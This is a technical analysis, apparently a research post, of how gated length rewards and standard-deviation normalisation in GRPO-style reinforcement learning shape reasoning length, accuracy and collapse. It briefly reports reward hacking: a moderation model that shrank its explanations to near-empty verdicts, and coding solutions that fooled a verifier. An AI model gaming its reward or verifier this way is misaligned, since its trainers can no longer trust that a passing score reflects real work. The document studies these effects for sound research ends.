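After GRPO training, the share of the model's AIME responses over the limit fell from 91.5% to 10.8%, and its AIME accuracy fell from 29.8% to 23.1%. On the easier MATH problems, accuracy fell only from 84.3% to 83.6%. With GDPO, accuracy was 29.4% on AIME and 86.2% on MATH, so the loss of accuracy depended on the training method as well as the reward.

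Liu and colleagues then tried to protect correctness in DeepSeek-R1-7B by lowering the weight of the length reward. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 had little effect. With GRPO, the share of AIME responses over the limit stayed between 2.1% and 2.5% at those weights and rose only to 4.9% at 0.25.

The break-even condition helps explain why such an easy reward dominates at almost any weight. At full weight, GRPO lowered AIME accuracy from 55.4% to 50.2%, a loss of about 5 points. At a weight of 0.5, the reward for a shorter response offsets accuracy losses of up to 50 points, and at 0.25, losses of up to 25. On a typical problem, the shorter response therefore still earns a much higher expected reward. Lowering the weight would matter only on problems where the limit reduces accuracy by an unusual amount.

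A gate had a much larger effect. When Liu and colleagues paid the length reward only for correct answers, the 7B model no longer rushed to maximise it at the start, and the correctness reward dipped only slightly before recovering. The results on AIME, with both rewards at full weight, were:

| Training of DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
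| GRPO, no gate | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, with gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, no gate | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, with gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate raised accuracy by 3.1 points with GRPO and 4.6 points with GDPO, but also produced many more long responses. Some of these are probably wrong, because the figures count all responses and a gate removes any reward for keeping a failed attempt short. The rise in the share of long responses from 2.1% to 29.2% therefore does not mean that a quarter of the responses needed the extra tokens.

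On the four other mathematics tests, the gate did not improve GRPO's accuracy, which fell from 94.1% to 93.2% on MATH, from 83.8% to 82.9% on AMC and from 60.2% to 59.1% on Olympiad Bench, and stayed at 53.2% on Minerva. The average over all five tests was 68.3% both with and without the gate, although the share of responses over the limit rose from 0.9% to 10.7% with it. With GDPO, the gate raised the average from 68.8% to 70.4%.

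Liu and colleagues conclude that the looser limit does not improve GRPO's accuracy, but their appendix shows that this holds only at full weight. With the gate, GRPO averaged 70.0% at a weight of 0.75 and 70.6% at 0.25, compared with 68.8% at 0.25 without the gate. On AIME at 0.25, the gated run reached 56.8% and the ungated run 53.3%.

The break-even condition gives a plausible reason. Under the gate, at a weight of 1, a short response earns more reward on average than a long one even if it is only a little more than half as accurate. At 0.25, it must be more than four-fifths as accurate. The weight also has a more regular effect with the gate in place. Lowering it from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 raised the share of GRPO's AIME responses over the limit from 29.2% to 38.3%, 43.8% and 51.2%. A developer who adds a gate should therefore probably lower the weight too, rather than treat the two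 as alternatives.

The size of these effects is somewhat uncertain. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and Liu and colleagues do not mention repeated runs for mathematics, though they did five for a separate task on using software tools. They also cut responses off at 8,000 tokens during training but allowed 32,000 in the tests, and they do not report a run with the correctness reward alone, so part of the fall from the original 55.4% may come from the cut-off. The comparison between gated and ungated runs avoids this problem because both used the same cut-off.

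### Results that the break-even condition does not explain

According to *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Yuan and colleagues had already shown with their Short-RL method (2025) that limiting length penalties to correct answers can make training more stable, but the reason was still unknown. The two inequalities partly explain this by showing which trade-offs no longer increase the reward once a gate is in place.

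*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared a length reward given only for correct answers with the same reward given for all answers. As expected, the gated version was more accurate on average. It also produced shorter responses. The inequalities suggest the opposite, since removing the reward for short wrong answers should not make responses shorter.

According to the paper, a length reward for every answer makes short wrong responses and long correct ones earn similar amounts, which weakens the pressure to shorten the correct ones. In the worked example, a short wrong response earns 0.30 without a gate, so a short correct response, at 1.30, stands out less from the rest of its group. If very short guesses are also rare at the start, the model has little chance to learn them, and the weaker signal on correct responses could decide the outcome. This explanation seems plausible, but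 the comparison does not test it directly.

Short reasoning can also take over without a brevity reward. With $w = 0$, both inequalities reduce to $p_S > p_L$, so short reasoning should take over only if it makes the model more accurate. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model rewarded for correctly labeling whether content broke a policy. Its explanations shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50, and some became practically empty statements followed by "True" or "False".

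The paper calls this reward hacking. On a two-way choice, though, long reasoning may add so little accuracy that $p_S$ and $p_L$ are nearly equal. This may have been true of the model in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* that ended up writing 9 tokens. A small bias elsewhere in the algorithm can then determine whether the model learns to write short or long responses. For example, GRPO's original formula averages over the tokens of each response, so it reinforces a short correct response more per token than a long one with the same advantage. A gate cannot help in such cases because there is no auxiliary reward to withhold.

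Multiplying rewards can also protect against hacked solutions that satisfy the verifier. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a verifier's reward with one from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the model's responses from human demonstrations. On a coding task called countdown, the model easily found hacked solutions that satisfied the verifier but that the discriminator could recognise. These solutions still earned the verifier's part of the reward when the two rewards were added, but earned nothing when they were multiplied, and performance was substantially better with multiplication.

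On bug fixing, adding the rewards and multiplying them gave similar results, because even adding them encouraged small edits like those in human fixes. The countdown result supports multiplying rewards when one of them is easy to exploit, but it does not support the ordinary gate $c(1 + w\,a)$, which would have given a reward of 1 to every hacked solution that got past the verifier.

The results on the size of the weight are the hardest to explain with the ungated inequality. Li and colleagues compared their multiplied reward with a plain sum and found that the sum reduced the task reward at every weight they tried, as the model quickly shortened its responses. Under the inequality, a small weight should do little harm except on problems the model hardly ever solves.

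They also trained models with Arora and Zanette's gated penalty at settings of 0.01 and 0.2, presumably the penalty weights. Accuracy on AIME 2024 barely changed, at 41.4% and 41.3% compared with 41.0% for plain GRPO. On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 76.0% and 60.5%, while the average response shrank from 5,788 tokens to 1,349 and 1,265.

The lower accuracy on the easier test is unsurprising, because a gate still favours short answers where they succeed fairly often. But with a weight of 0.01, shortening answers should raise the expected reward only if the relative loss of accuracy is at most 1%, and accuracy fell by 13%. With a weight of 0.2, the limit is 20%, and accuracy fell by 31%. If Li and colleagues computed advantages for these runs in the usual way, the likely cause is dividing by the group's standard deviation. When every response in a group is correct, this turns length-based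 reward differences of less than 0.01 into full-sized advantages, just as it does when every response is wrong.

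## What advantage normalisation does on easy and hard problems

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the same brevity bonus can have no effect on one problem and dominate the update on another, depending on how many rollouts are correct.

### Correctness alone

Start with a plain 0/1 reward, and let $p$ be the share of correct rollouts in a group. The mean reward is then $p$. A correct rollout lies $1-p$ above it and an incorrect one $p$ below it, so the variance is

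$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

Dividing by the square root of this gives the advantages, which *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives in the same way:

$$A_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

The rarer outcome gets the larger advantage. If one rollout in eight is correct, it gets +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If seven are correct, each of them gets +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. (With the slightly larger standard deviation in *SPPO* (2026), which divides by $G-1$, 2.65 becomes 2.47.)

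A lone success gets a large advantage, but that doesn't mean hard problems dominate training. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the whole update from one problem equals

$$\sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ is the average direction that makes the correct rollouts more likely and $\bar{s}_-$ the same for the incorrect ones. Without the division, the factor would be $\sigma^2$. In a group of eight, $\sigma$ is 0.33 with one correct rollout and 0.5 with four. The half-solved problem therefore moves the model more either way, by a factor of 1.5 with the division and 2.3 without it. The division gives very easy and very hard problems extra weight, but only relative to what they would otherwise have had.

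*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this extra weight a question-level difficulty bias. Its alternative, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), leaves out the division, so that an advantage is just the reward minus the group mean. For large groups, the extra weight that GRPO gives to a small improvement in the pass rate is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

which is 2 at a pass rate of 50% and 4.6 at 5% or 95%. Dr. GRPO gives every improvement a weight of 1.

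This weight is the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, so with large groups GRPO maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over all problems, while Dr. GRPO maximises the average pass rate. Raising a pass rate from 5% to 10% adds 0.19 to GRPO's objective, but raising it from 50% to 55% adds only 0.10. Bay and Yearick credit this reading to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) also derives it. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer GRPO's objective, or any other rescaling, to the plain pass rate. A sufficiently flexible model maximises each of these objectives by always answering correctly, so the choice affects only the path training takes to that maximum.

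### What changes in small groups

The arcsine formula describes the average update if the group's pass rate equals the model's true pass rate. Real groups are small, and many contain only right or only wrong answers. The rewards in these groups have zero standard deviation, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that implementations typically mask or skip such groups.

Bay and Yearick estimated how much this matters using Llama-3.1-8B's pass rates on a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems. In groups of eight, 44% of problems would produce no update. With very large groups, problems with pass rates below 10% or above 90% would account for 13.9% of the total update without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, their share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

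The simulation treated each problem as a single adjustable number, with no language model and no transfer between problems. After 150 steps, the quarter of problems that started out hardest reached an average pass rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. Part of the gap may come from step size, because leaving out the division at least halves every advantage. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a reduction of nearly a factor of three for a group of eight with one correct rollout.

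Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, identify another effect of small groups. Suppose the model solves a problem 5% of the time. About two-thirds of its groups of eight contain no correct rollout and provide no learning signal. In the remaining third, the group's pass rate is at least 12.5% and averages about 15%, three times the true rate. This makes correct answers look less rare than they are, so they get too small an advantage. On easy problems, wrong answers get too small a penalty for the same reason.

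Dividing by the standard deviation does not remove this bias. The only correct rollout in a group of eight gets an advantage of 2.65, but it would get 4.36 if the advantage were computed from the true pass rate of 5%. The group size therefore limits how much extra weight hard problems can get.

Yang and colleagues note that the mean-centred advantage is biased only among groups with both right and wrong answers. Over all groups, its error averages out to zero. Bay and Yearick also show that subtracting the group mean is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to an estimator that gives the correct update on average. Yang and colleagues report better results after reweighting problems by difficulty, but this may be only because hard problems benefit from extra weight, not because Dr. GRPO's average update was wrong.

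Experiments that leave out the division have had mixed results. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), which trains models to express how sure they are, leaving it out raised the score by 0.06 on average. Leaving it out worked much less well in a test with two rewards, described below.

### A gated brevity bonus in groups of eight

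Now add a brevity bonus with a hard gate. With $w = 0.3$ and a brevity score of 1 for short responses and 0 for long ones, a short correct response earns 1.3, a long correct one earns 1, and a wrong one earns 0. GRPO turns these rewards into the following advantages:

| Correct rollouts out of eight | Short and correct | Long and correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 |
| One, short or long | 2.65 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
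| Four, two of them short | 1.24 | 0.73 | −0.98 |
| Seven, four of them short | 0.67 | −0.06 | −2.49 |
| Eight, four of them short | 1.00 | −1.00 | – |

When only one rollout in a group is correct, its length does not affect its advantage. Every other reward is zero, so its distance from the mean and the standard deviation are both proportional to its reward, which cancels when one is divided by the other. The length bonus affects advantages once two correct responses in a group differ in length, and its effect grows with the number of correct responses. The gap in advantage between short and long correct responses is 0.51 with four correct, 0.73 with seven and 2 with eight.

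Eight correct rollouts give twice as many responses to compare as four, which would double the total push towards brevity even without dividing by the standard deviation. The division raises the factor from two to almost eight, because the standard deviation is much smaller when no wrong answers spread the rewards apart. The correctness gate and normalisation together therefore put most of the length pressure on problems the model already solves, which is usually where a developer wants it.

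With seven correct rollouts, the long correct responses get a slightly negative advantage. This happens whenever $w$ times the number of short correct responses exceeds the number of wrong ones. Here $0.3 \times 4 = 1.2$, and there is only one wrong response. The gate still gives every correct response a higher reward than the wrong one, but training makes the long correct ones less likely.

### Why the weight cancels

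When all eight responses are correct, each reward is $1 + w\,a$. Subtracting the mean removes the 1, and what remains is proportional to $w$, as is the standard deviation. The advantages are therefore

$$A = \frac{w(a - \bar{a})}{w\,\sigma_a} = \frac{a - \bar{a}}{\sigma_a},$$

where $\bar a$ and $\sigma_a$ are the mean and standard deviation of the brevity scores. The general formula that Li and colleagues give for additive length rewards reduces to the same expression. Lowering $w$ from 0.3 to 0.01 shrinks the gap between short and long from 0.51 to 0.02 in the group with four correct responses, but leaves it at 2 in the group with eight.

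Normalisation also cancels the size of the length differences. Suppose all eight responses are correct and run from 1,000 to 1,007 tokens, one token apart. The shortest gets an advantage of +1.53 and the longest −1.53. The advantages would be the same if the responses ran from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens in steps of 1,000. Training therefore pushes a model to shorten its answers to an easy problem just as strongly after it has removed all the waste from them.

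This can invalidate the break-even condition, which assumes that training favours whichever kind of response has the higher average reward. Suppose that on an easy problem long responses succeed 95% of the time and short ones 85%, half of the responses are short, and $w = 0.01$. The average reward is 0.95 for a long response and about 0.86 for a short one, so without the division training would favour long responses. But in 43% of groups all eight rollouts are correct, and there the division turns a bonus of 0.01 into an advantage of about +1 for short responses and −1 for long ones. Averaged over all groups, the GRPO update favours short responses, even though they fail three times as often.

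Groups with only correct answers are much more common on easy problems, which would also explain why Li and colleagues saw accuracy fall at this weight on MATH-500 but not on AIME.

### Without a gate, the hardest problems get the full penalty

Without a gate, the weight $w$ also cancels when every rollout is wrong, so four short wrong answers each get an advantage of +1 and four long ones get −1, whether $w$ is 0.3 or 0.0003. Such a group teaches the model to give shorter wrong answers but nothing about solving the problem.

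One correct response in the group does not fully prevent this. Suppose that at $w = 0.3$ the group contains one long correct response, four short wrong ones and three long wrong ones. The correct response gets an advantage of +2.36, the short wrong ones +0.08 and the long wrong ones −0.90. The update still favours the correct response most, but it makes the short wrong ones slightly more likely and the long wrong ones much less likely. With a gate, all seven wrong responses would get −0.38.

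A small weight offers little protection. On a hard problem where long responses succeed 5% of the time and short ones never do, again with half of the responses short and $w = 0.01$, long responses earn 0.05 on average and short ones 0.01. The plain sum should therefore favour long responses. But 82% of groups contain no correct answer, and in these the division gives the short responses the full advantage, so the average update strongly favours them. By the same calculation, even a negligible weight would favour short responses that never succeed until long ones succeeded about a quarter of the time.

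Full-strength advantages in groups without a correct answer could also explain why the plain sum did harm at every weight Li and colleagues tried. A gate removes these advantages.

### Small constants and discarded groups

Most implementations add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Davis and Recht show that, with a correctness reward alone, a larger $\varepsilon$ brings GRPO's objective closer to the plain pass rate. The constant also limits how much the division magnifies small differences, but only when the standard deviation is not much larger than $\varepsilon$. If the eight responses from 1,000 to 1,007 tokens have brevity scores of $1 - \ell/10{,}000$ and $w$ is 0.3, the standard deviation is about 0.00007, and setting $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ reduces the largest advantage from 1.53 to 0.62. For a short-or-long bonus with $w = 0.01$, the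 standard deviation in an evenly split group is 0.005, and the same $\varepsilon$ only reduces the advantages from ±1 to ±0.98.

Discarding groups has a larger effect. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, samples extra problems and keeps only groups with both right and wrong answers. This removes the all-wrong groups, where a tiny length reward acts at full strength if there is no gate, but with a gate it also removes the all-correct groups that supply most of the pressure to be brief, including the excessive pressure on answers that are already short. DAPO's filter may therefore discard much of the useful signal for a developer who wants shorter answers to easy problems.

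To remove groups in which every answer is wrong, the filter has to test correctness rather than total reward. Under an ungated length reward, eight wrong answers of different lengths have different total rewards, so a filter that discards only groups with identical totals would keep them. Liu and colleagues used DAPO's sampling in their mathematics experiments. If their filter tested only correctness, all-wrong groups cannot have caused the accuracy loss they saw without a gate.

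Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, makes the size of the advantages depend on the weight $w$ again. In a group of eight correct answers, half of them short, the advantages are ±0.15 at $w = 0.3$ and ±0.005 at $w = 0.01$. The same holds for a group of eight wrong answers without a gate. Without the division, average rewards determine the direction of the update, as the break-even condition assumes.

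### Normalising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues' GDPO keeps the division but applies it to each reward separately, in three steps:

1. Within each group, subtract the mean of each reward and divide by that reward's own standard deviation.
2. Multiply the results by the developer's weights and add them up for each rollout.
3. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole batch of problems, and divide by their standard deviation over the batch.

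The last step keeps the overall scale stable however many rewards there are. Liu and colleagues found that training sometimes failed to converge without it.

GDPO was designed because GRPO can give the same advantages to groups with quite different rewards. For example, GRPO gives two rollouts with total rewards of 0 and 1 the same pair of advantages as two rollouts with totals of 0 and 2, although the rollout that earned 2 satisfied both objectives. GDPO makes the second pair's advantages twice as large as the first pair's.

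Similarly, under GDPO with equal weights, a lone correct answer gets an advantage of 2.65 for its correctness. If it is also short, it is the only response to earn the gated length reward, which adds another 2.65, for a total of 5.29 before batch scaling. If it is long, no response earns the length reward, and the total stays at 2.65. At $w = 0.3$, the short answer's total is 3.44.

The table compares the two methods at $w = 0.3$, with GDPO's values again before the batch scaling:

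| Correct rollouts out of eight | GRPO, short / long | GDPO, short / long |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.65 / 2.65 | 3.44 / 2.65 |
| Four, two of them short | 1.24 / 0.73 | 1.52 / 0.83 |
| Seven, four of them short | 0.67 / −0.06 | 0.68 / 0.08 |
| Eight, four of them short | 1.00 / −1.00 | 0.30 / −0.30 |

GDPO restores length pressure on hard problems and reduces it on problems the model always solves. Whether this is desirable depends on how the model gets its rare successes. A short correct answer may be a lucky guess, and GDPO reinforces it more strongly than a long derivation of the same answer. GRPO reinforces the two equally when each is the only success in its group, which gives some accidental protection against rewarding guesses.

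GDPO applies the weights after the division, so the weight no longer cancels. In a group of eight correct answers, or eight wrong ones if there is no gate, a bonus with $w = 0.01$ gives advantages of ±0.01 instead of ±1. The batch scaling changes the absolute size of these advantages but not their size relative to those of other groups. However, the size of the length differences still cancels, so a group whose responses differ by a few tokens gets the same length pressure as one whose responses differ by thousands.

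In Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, GDPO with a gate was more accurate on AIME than GRPO with a gate, so the extra pressure to shorten responses on hard problems did not obviously reduce accuracy. But a reward that kept rising as responses got shorter would be a harder test than their 4,000-token limit.

### A test with two rewards

Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when GRPO simply drops the division. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to call external tools such as a weather service. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, depending on whether the model chose the right tools and filled in the right parameters. A format reward gave 1 for a correctly laid-out response and 0 otherwise, with no gate. They ran each method five times, for 100 steps with four rollouts per question, and averaged the results on a standard set of tool-calling tests:

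| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division, the model learned to choose tools about as well, but it never learned the format. Liu and colleagues conclude that removing the division can make training with several rewards unstable.

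The different ranges of the rewards offer a more specific explanation. Within a group, the correctness reward could vary by six points and the format reward by only one. When all four rollouts had equal correctness scores, GRPO's division magnified any difference in format to the same scale as correctness differences in other groups. Without the division, format differences stayed small by comparison. The model may therefore have learned the format because of the same magnification that makes a tiny length penalty dangerous.

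The experiment cannot confirm this, because its settings came from an earlier recipe for ordinary GRPO, and Liu and colleagues report the version without the division only for the smaller of their two models. A larger weight on the format reward might have been enough. The result is also weak evidence about gated length rewards, because they often have no natural stopping point, unlike a format reward.

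### Do wrong answers distort the length comparison?

Peng and colleagues give another reason to separate the two rewards. They argue that wrong answers dilute the baseline against which GRPO judges the length of correct ones. With the gated penalty $c(1 - \gamma\,\ell)$, and before any division, the advantage of a correct response of length $\ell_i$ is

$$A_i = (1 - \rho) - \gamma\left(\ell_i - \rho\,\bar{L}\right),$$

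where $\rho$ is the group's pass rate and $\bar L$ is the average length of its correct responses. Peng and colleagues point out that the formula compares $\ell_i$ with $\rho\bar L$ rather than $\bar L$. At a pass rate of 25% and an average length of 3,000 tokens, it would measure a correct response against only 750 tokens, and so punish it too much.

The algebra is right, but the conclusion does not follow. The baseline is the same for every response in the group, so it cancels when one compares two correct ones:

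$$A_i - A_j = -\gamma\,(\ell_i - \ell_j).$$

Wrong answers cannot change how much the mean-centred advantage favours a short correct response over a long one, because the pass rate does not appear in the difference between the two responses' advantages.

If $\gamma = 1/10{,}000$ and two responses in a group of eight are correct, one of 2,000 tokens and one of 4,000, they earn 0.8 and 0.6. The group mean is 0.175, so their advantages are 0.625 and 0.425. If all eight responses were correct, four of each length, the advantages would be 0.1 for the short responses and −0.1 for the long ones. The gap is 0.2 in both groups, but a long correct response has a much higher advantage in the first group, where the baseline is supposedly diluted.

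Rearranging the formula shows what the baseline does:

$$A_i = (1-\rho)(1 - \gamma\bar{L}) - \gamma\,(\ell_i - \bar{L}).$$

The last term already compares the length of each correct response with the average correct length, as Peng and colleagues want. The first term is the same for all correct responses and measures how much more reward they get on average than wrong ones. A length penalty lowers the first term because it reduces the average reward for correct answers. This weakens the push towards correctness but doesn't change the comparison of lengths. A length bonus would raise the first term instead.

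Dividing by the standard deviation does let wrong answers affect the length comparison, but they weaken the length pressure. In the group with two correct responses, the standard deviation is 0.31, so the gap between short and long correct responses becomes 0.65. In the group with eight, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the gap is 2. Peng and colleagues say that dilution weakens the efficiency signal in the version of their method that keeps the shared baseline, which is hard to reconcile with their earlier claim that the shared baseline over-penalises correct answers. Computing length advantages among correct responses only, as they propose, can still be useful, chiefly for setting the strength of the length pressure independently of the correctness reward.

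The baseline cancels for any reward, but the usual reason for subtracting a group mean assumes that a response's reward depends only on that response. Many length rewards, including those in *Kimi k1.5* and by Arora and Zanette, break this assumption by scoring a response relative to the others in its group. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that subtracting the group mean then changes the objective. A response gains by lowering the rewards of the others as well as by earning a high reward itself.

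If a length reward always sums to zero over the group, because longer responses lose whatever shorter ones gain, no policy can raise the group's total length reward. A method that maximised that total would therefore ignore the length reward. Gao and colleagues show that GRPO instead amplifies it by $G/(G-1)$, or 8/7 in a group of eight, compared with a method that subtracts no group mean. The reward favours responses that are shorter than the rest of the group, so the pressure to shorten continues however short they have all become.

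## What happens when length penalties reach wrong answers

When every rollout in a group is wrong, dividing by the standard deviation scales even a tiny length penalty up to full strength. Lee and colleagues tested this effect over a long training run. They kept a brevity bonus on correct answers, added length terms of different sizes to wrong ones, and checked whether the model stopped reasoning.

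### Five training runs

They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, on about 15,000 mathematics problems for 1,200 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the model's original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. Apart from a format reward, the reward was

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.3\,(1 - \ell/L) & \text{if correct} \\ -\beta\,(1 - \ell/L) & \text{if wrong,} \end{cases}$$

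where $\ell$ is the number of reasoning tokens and $L$ is the limit of 8,192. With $\beta = 0$ this is a hard gate. Before training, the model solved 88.8% of MATH-500 with 5,553 tokens per response. The table gives accuracy and average tokens after that:

| Step | β = 0, seed A | β = 0, seed B | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86.2% / 5,142 | 87.8% / 4,753 | 89.2% / 4,666 | 88.0% / 4,793 | 88.2% / 5,111 |
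| 400 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 86.8% / 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0% / 3,937 | 80.6% / 1,634 | 76.0% / 1,598 | 83.8% / 1,823 | 87.6% / 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 62.8% / 832 | 82.8% / 1,812 |
| 1,000 | 87.8% / 2,571 | 55.8% / 984 | 62.4% / 881 | 56.0% / 594 | 67.8% / 1,392 |
| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 | 61.8% / 991 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

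Every run with $\beta$ above 0 collapsed, and so did one of the two gated runs, which finished with the lowest accuracy of all the runs. Until step 800, that gated run was hard to distinguish from the run with $\beta = 0.01$.

Lee and colleagues conclude that a continuous length term on wrong answers leads to collapse at any size, and that a gate is necessary but not sufficient for stability. These five runs only weakly support the first claim. Four of them collapsed, and even if $\beta$ had no effect, the run that didn't collapse would be a gated one 40% of the time.

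The surviving run had also deteriorated more than its MATH-500 score suggests. That score fell 3.4 points in the last 200 steps. By then, the run's accuracy had fallen from 55.3% to 33.2% on OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems, and from 30.0% to 10.0% on AIME 2025. It may have been heading for the same collapse more slowly.

Lee and colleagues call a run collapsed when its average reasoning on MATH-500 drops below about 500 tokens and its accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps or more. The totals in the table also include the final response, so a run listed at 1,600 tokens can meet this definition only if more than two-thirds of its output comes after the reasoning. This can happen because the length penalty counts only reasoning tokens, and a model can avoid it by moving its working into the final response.

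### Why the advantages cannot diverge

Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to two effects. In groups with both right and wrong answers, the penalty steadily shortens the wrong ones. In groups with only wrong answers, they argue, the advantages grow without limit as the lengths converge, and the resulting spikes push the model's answers towards zero length.

The steady push is very small at $\beta = 0.01$. The shortest and longest possible wrong answers differ by 0.01 in reward. With a standard deviation of about 0.45, which is typical of a mixed group, that is a difference of 0.02 in advantage. The same difference in length between two correct answers produces an advantage difference of about 0.67. The weaker push seems unlikely to cause a collapse, since seed A did not collapse, at least on MATH-500, under one thirty times stronger.

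Lee and colleagues' argument about spikes contains a mistake. For a group of two wrong answers, they first calculate that each advantage has size 1, then state that it tends to infinity as the two lengths converge. But each reward lies $|r_1 - r_2|/2$ from the mean, and the standard deviation is also $|r_1 - r_2|/2$, so each advantage has size 1 whether the answers differ by one token or five thousand. Gao and colleagues likewise point out that in a group of two, normalisation keeps only the sign of the reward difference. The proof in Lee and colleagues' appendix reaches infinity by shrinking the standard deviation of the lengths while holding the difference between them fixed, which is impossible with two answers.

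Larger groups have a limit too. Let $d_i$ be the distance of one reward from the group mean. All the distances sum to zero, so the other $G-1$ sum to $-d_i$, and their squares add up to at least $d_i^2/(G-1)$. Therefore

$$G\sigma^2 \;\ge\; d_i^2 + \frac{d_i^2}{G-1} = \frac{G}{G-1}\,d_i^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad |A_i| = \frac{|d_i|}{\sigma} \le \sqrt{G-1}.$$

In a group of 16, a single response's advantage can be at most 3.87 in magnitude, or 3.75 if the implementation divides by $G-1$ when it computes the standard deviation. The formulas in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* imply that plain GRPO reaches this limit whenever a group has exactly one correct answer. A length penalty in an all-wrong group therefore never gives a response an advantage larger in magnitude than a lone correct answer normally gets. The squared advantages in a group also average 1, so the advantages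 as a whole do not grow as the lengths converge. Once the lengths are nearly identical, the small constant in the denominator dominates and the advantages shrink toward zero.

Lee and colleagues also measured the share of groups with identical rewards. In the runs that collapsed, this share passed one half about 200 steps before accuracy fell, while in stable runs it stayed below 35%. This also fits poorly with spikes, because groups with identical rewards contribute nothing to the update, but the share may still be a useful warning sign.

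In an all-wrong group, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the coefficient $\beta$, so a penalty with $\beta = 0.01$ has the same effect as one with $\beta = 0.10$. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tested this on a different kind of reward. Its agents carried out simulated household tasks and earned a small extra reward for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. The runs with weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all collapsed, and the agents finished only 0% to 1% of their tasks. The size of the advantages showed no trend across the weights. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, performance returned to that of an agent without the extra reward.

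The advantages in that study reached 7 to 9. This was possible because the software normalised over the individual steps of all the attempts, up to 200 at a time, which raises the limit to about 14. Normalising over groups of four attempts would not allow values that high. How large an advantage a single response can get therefore depends on what an implementation counts as a group.

Lee and colleagues did not run the corresponding test without the division. It is also unclear how often their model produced all-wrong groups. If the model solves a problem 20% of the time, all 16 rollouts are wrong in only 2.8% of groups, but at 5% this rises to 44%. All-correct groups are equally common at pass rates of 80% and 95%, respectively. If the training problems were about as hard as MATH-500, the model would have produced far more all-correct groups than all-wrong ones. The weight of 0.3 on brevity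 also cancels in all-correct groups, so the pressure to shorten correct answers acts at full strength with or without a gate. This would explain why a gated run could collapse. Dai and colleagues also saw a collapse under a gated penalty.

Responses can get shorter without a length reward. *Cliff* (2026), which proposes a way of rewarding the correct part of a failed attempt, proves that plain GRPO pushes towards longer responses only when the correct rollouts in a group are longer than the wrong ones, and towards shorter responses when the wrong ones are longer. In Lee and colleagues' run with only a correctness reward, response length fell from 5,553 to 4,091 tokens by step 1,000, while accuracy stayed at 88.8%.

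### Did the penalty favour short wrong answers?

The published reward for wrong answers, $-\beta(1 - \ell/L)$, increases with length, so it favours *long* wrong answers over short ones. This is the opposite of the theory, where the length term is $-\beta\ell$.

The appendix, which lists the exact formulas, repeats the published version, so this is not just a slip in one equation. The comparison also includes ReCut and GRPO-LEAD, two earlier attempts to shorten reasoning, and their listed formulas do not favour short wrong answers either:

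| Method | Reward for a wrong answer | Wrong answers it favours | MATH-500 at step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10 | $-\beta(1-\ell/L)$ | Long | 61.8% to 66.2% |
| ReCut | $-1/\ell$ | Long | 65.6%, 943 tokens |
| GRPO-LEAD | $-1$ | Neither | 55.8%, 1,005 tokens |
| Plain length penalty | $-0.3\,\ell/L$ | Short | 68.0%, 561 tokens |

Only the plain length penalty, $c - 0.3\,\ell/L$, gives shorter wrong answers a higher reward. Lee and colleagues list it as equivalent to $\beta = 0.3$, but in their general formula it corresponds to $\beta = -0.3$ plus a constant. GRPO-LEAD, as they define it, treats all wrong answers alike and applies its length term only to correct ones, so it collapsed despite being a gated method by their own criterion.

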